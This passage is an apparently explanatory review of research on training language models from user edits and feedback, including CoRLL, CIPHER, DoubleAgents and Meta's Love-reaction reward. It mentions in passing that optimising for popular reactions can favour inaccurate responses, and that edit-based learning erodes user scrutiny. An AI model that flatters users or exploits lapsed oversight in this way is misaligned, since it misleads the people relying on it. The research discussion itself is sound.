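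A strong editor revised each draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while a weak editor used only a random selection of them. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each kind of editor. They then tested every model, including those trained on weak edits, for 200 rounds with the strong editor. The table shows the mean edit cost per round, averaged over three runs. Lower is better, and the value can exceed 1 because an editor can add more words than the draft contained.

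| Training method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

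For imitation on summaries, strong edits nearly halved the cost while weak edits barely reduced it, which fits the theory. On emails, the difference between strong and weak edits was small compared with the variation between runs.

Preference training did better than imitation when the edits were weak, as predicted. But on summaries with strong edits, it made the model worse than no training, possibly because models trained with the preference loss tended to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit. The theory doesn't explain why better edits should lead to a worse model. For all methods, the researchers cut off any output after 200 repeated characters. Training on a log of ordinary drafts and edits can't rule out endless repetition, but the experiment didn't test whether the log's poor coverage caused it. Li and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in robot policies trained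 only on comparisons.

Adding the two losses, L_prefer + λ L_imitate, gave by far the best summaries. The imitation term trains the model to produce a specific text, and the preference term trains it on what to avoid. But with weak edits of emails, the combination did no better than the untrained model. Misra and colleagues suggest that they chose a poor value of λ because they selected it by how well the model predicted held-out edits rather than by how much editing its drafts needed.

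A developer can also keep all three trained models and let users' edits decide between them. After trying each model once, the system picks the one with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α √(log t / n)

where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the system has used that model, and α sets how much it explores. The subtracted term is large for models it has rarely used, so a model that had bad luck early on gets another chance. Both ways of combining methods avoided very bad results. In each one's worst setting, the cost was about 0.16 above that of the best method, compared with 0.58 for imitation alone and 0.87 for preference training alone. Choosing during use has a price, because some users receive drafts from the worse models while the system finds out which is best. Unread drafts would also mislead it, since each one counts as a success.

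The main patterns remained when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replaced Qwen as the editor in testing, so the models had learned more than Qwen's habits. But no people took part, and Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work. Their simulated editors read every draft and followed a fixed list of preferences. The weak editor left out preferences at random, whereas a real person in a hurry may leave the hardest faults alone. Misra and colleagues name coding assistants as an application, but the experiments include no code.

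### Learning while people edit

Two years earlier, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, had adapted Shivaswamy and Joachims' coactive learning to language models. Their algorithm, CoRLL, updates the model while people are using it:

1. The model generates several responses to a prompt.
2. The system shows the user the response with the highest implied reward, which is the same log-probability ratio as in DPO.
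3. The user edits the response, and the system stores the edited version as preferred.
4. After a batch of typically 64 such pairs, the model takes one DPO training step.

As in the original method, the model proposes the response it scores highest, so any real improvement by the user shows that the model ranked the two versions incorrectly. In standard RLHF, the user picks the better of two generated responses, which the model may already have ranked correctly.

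Tucker and colleagues extend the original guarantee from weighted sums of features to any scoring function:

average regret ≤ (average slack + average ranking loss) / α

Here α is again the fraction of the possible improvement the user makes, and the ranking loss is the reward at stake in the pairs the model ranks wrongly. If users always close a third of the gap and the average ranking loss is 0.1, regret averages at most 0.3. For weighted sums, the ranking loss is known to shrink over time. Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula for neural networks, so their theorem only shows that a model that learns to rank edits correctly will also write better drafts.

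They tested CoRLL on three standard tasks: writing positive film reviews with a 124-million-parameter model, summarising online posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, and acting as a helpful and harmless assistant with a 13-billion-parameter model. CoRLL learned faster than standard RLHF on all three, even when the improvements were small or noisy. But editing a response takes longer than choosing between two, so comparing the methods by number of examples favours CoRLL unless people would have made the edits anyway.

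### Turning edits into written preferences

Retraining a large model separately for every user is expensive and may invalidate the developer's pre-release safety testing. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework that leaves the model unchanged. The system infers a written description of what the user likes and adds it to later prompts. The user can read and correct the description, which isn't possible with a change to billions of parameters.

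CIPHER, their algorithm for doing this, repeats five steps:

1. It finds the past documents most similar to the new one, for example the five closest, and retrieves the descriptions stored with them.
2. The language model merges these into one short description, such as "brief, with bullet points".
3. The model writes a draft using that description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit cost is above a threshold, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description that explains the edit.
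5. The system stores the description with the new document. If the user changed little or nothing, it stores the one it used for the draft.

Looking up similar documents matters because one person may want informal emails to friends and formal ones to colleagues. In the last step, CIPHER treats the description used to generate an unedited draft as confirmed, even if the user never read the draft. Other methods that learn from unedited drafts have the same weakness.

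In Gao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user. The summary task used five types of document and the email task used four, each with its own hidden preferences. The simulated user first decided whether a draft was acceptable and only then edited it, because GPT-4 changed every draft when asked to edit directly. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds.

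| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits copied into the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER with five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preferences given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Measuring document similarity differently raised the reduction for emails to 73%. Using a single description for all documents was worse than no learning on summaries, because it applied the style of one document type to others. Copying past edits into the prompt used over twice as much text as CIPHER for summaries and nearly six times as much for emails.

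The summaries still needed five times as much editing as those written with the true preferences. The model's most common fault was in explaining edits. It often failed to mention that the user wanted short texts, and sometimes missed that they wanted the text to address the reader as "you". For news articles, where the hidden preferences described playful stories for young children, it tended to write "whimsical". A roughly correct description can therefore omit the instruction that would have saved the most editing.

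Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and their majority vote favoured CIPHER over copied edits in 73% of the pairs. In the second, three people edited a mix of summaries written by CIPHER and summaries written with the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the others. The researchers told participants which style to prefer, so the tests show how well CIPHER met a stated preference, not whether it could learn a person's own.

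Gao and colleagues argue that developers should ask permission before learning from edits and let users withdraw it at any time. With CIPHER, a developer can honor a withdrawal by deleting the user's whole history. Deleting a single entry is less reliable, since the system may already have merged its description into later ones.

Misra and colleagues later used modified versions of the same tasks in their experiments on fine-tuning. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the models, the simulated users and the calculation of edit cost all differ.

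### Editing an agent's plans

Language models now also carry out tasks over many steps, so users can correct a plan before the agent acts on it. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that organises university seminars by email. The agent tracks who has replied, proposes a plan such as asking four speakers for their available dates, and drafts the emails. The user can approve or change the plan, the individual actions and the drafts. Correcting the plan is the most efficient, because one change can prevent the same mistake in all four emails.

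The system stores what it learns from these changes in three forms. Policies are written rules, such as sending a reminder after two working days without a reply. Templates record the user's style. Stop hooks are conditions under which the agent must ask before continuing. In the paper's main example, the organiser fixes the date format in one email, and the next draft uses the corrected format. When a speaker then asks to present by video, none of the rules covers the request, so the agent asks what to do, and the organiser's answer becomes a new rule.

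Written rules help only if the agent finds the relevant ones. On 30 scenarios from the user study, the agent found them much more accurately when it worked from a summary of the task's progress than from lists of speakers and time slots. Its F1 score, which falls when it retrieves irrelevant rules or misses relevant ones, was 0.70 with the summary and at most 0.27 without. In a separate test with 100 messages, the system recognised with 93% accuracy whether a message fell outside the existing rules.

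Ten people used DoubleAgents on two consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their rating of effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 (p = 0.054), and their rating of how well the rules and templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12. One participant said they made fewer edits because the system had picked up their greetings and closings. The study did not compare DoubleAgents with a version that did not learn, and people may also have found the second day easier because they knew the interface.

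Participants became very comfortable letting the agent draft emails, but were less comfortable letting it send them unchecked. Their average rating for sending rose from about 3 to 4.3, but it hardly changed for emails that asked a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that they would want to check these emails because they usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

Some participants also checked less as their trust grew. One planned to stop reading the replies one by one on the second day. Another skimmed a reply and thought the matter was settled until the system flagged that it wasn't. Edit cost can therefore fall either because the drafts have improved or because the user has stopped looking closely. A system that learns from edits tends to make its own feedback less reliable as it gains the user's trust. Stop hooks help because they direct the user's attention to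 the points where a mistake is most likely.

Two organisers later used the system to invite 27 speakers to three real events, approving every action. Both said it fitted their work well, but real correspondence raised problems that the simulations hadn't, and they had to keep adjusting the rules and the tone. All the tests involved scheduling, so it is unclear how well such rules would work for other tasks.

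### What developers collect

Developers have also paid people to edit responses. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta described asking annotators to improve the response they had chosen, which ranked the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. A reward model trained on pairs that include the edited response might only learn to recognise human writing. The pair of chosen and rejected responses can't teach it that, because a model wrote both. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data (2025) includes responses that people revised to address written feedback, and NVIDIA used them to train a model to make such revisions.

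These annotators edited because it was their job, while a user edits to get a usable email or a working program. The user therefore has a stronger reason to fix what matters to them, but also to stop once the result is good enough.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much commercial writing and coding tools learn from their users' edits. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert describes collecting human data as one of the least transparent parts of the process. He notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Lambert also stresses that such data works best when the responses come from a recent version of the model being trained. In edit logs, only the draft can meet this condition, because the user wrote the edited version, and the drafts go out of date when the developer releases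 a new model.

Developers have reported more on simpler signals from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a "Love" reaction. Training a language model with this reward increased such reactions by 28% in live tests. Signals from ordinary use can therefore change a deployed model's behaviour, but a popular response may be inaccurate. The researchers combined the reward with separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. A developer who trained on edit cost would have similar reasons to add other objectives.

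In a chat window, users often can't edit the model's response, so they object in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted such reactions from two large collections of conversations. They tested training on what users had asked for, such as a clarification, as well as on whether users were satisfied. This improved answers to short, human-designed questions but not to longer, more complex ones. An objection indicates that something was wrong, and perhaps what, but unlike an edit it doesn't include a corrected response.
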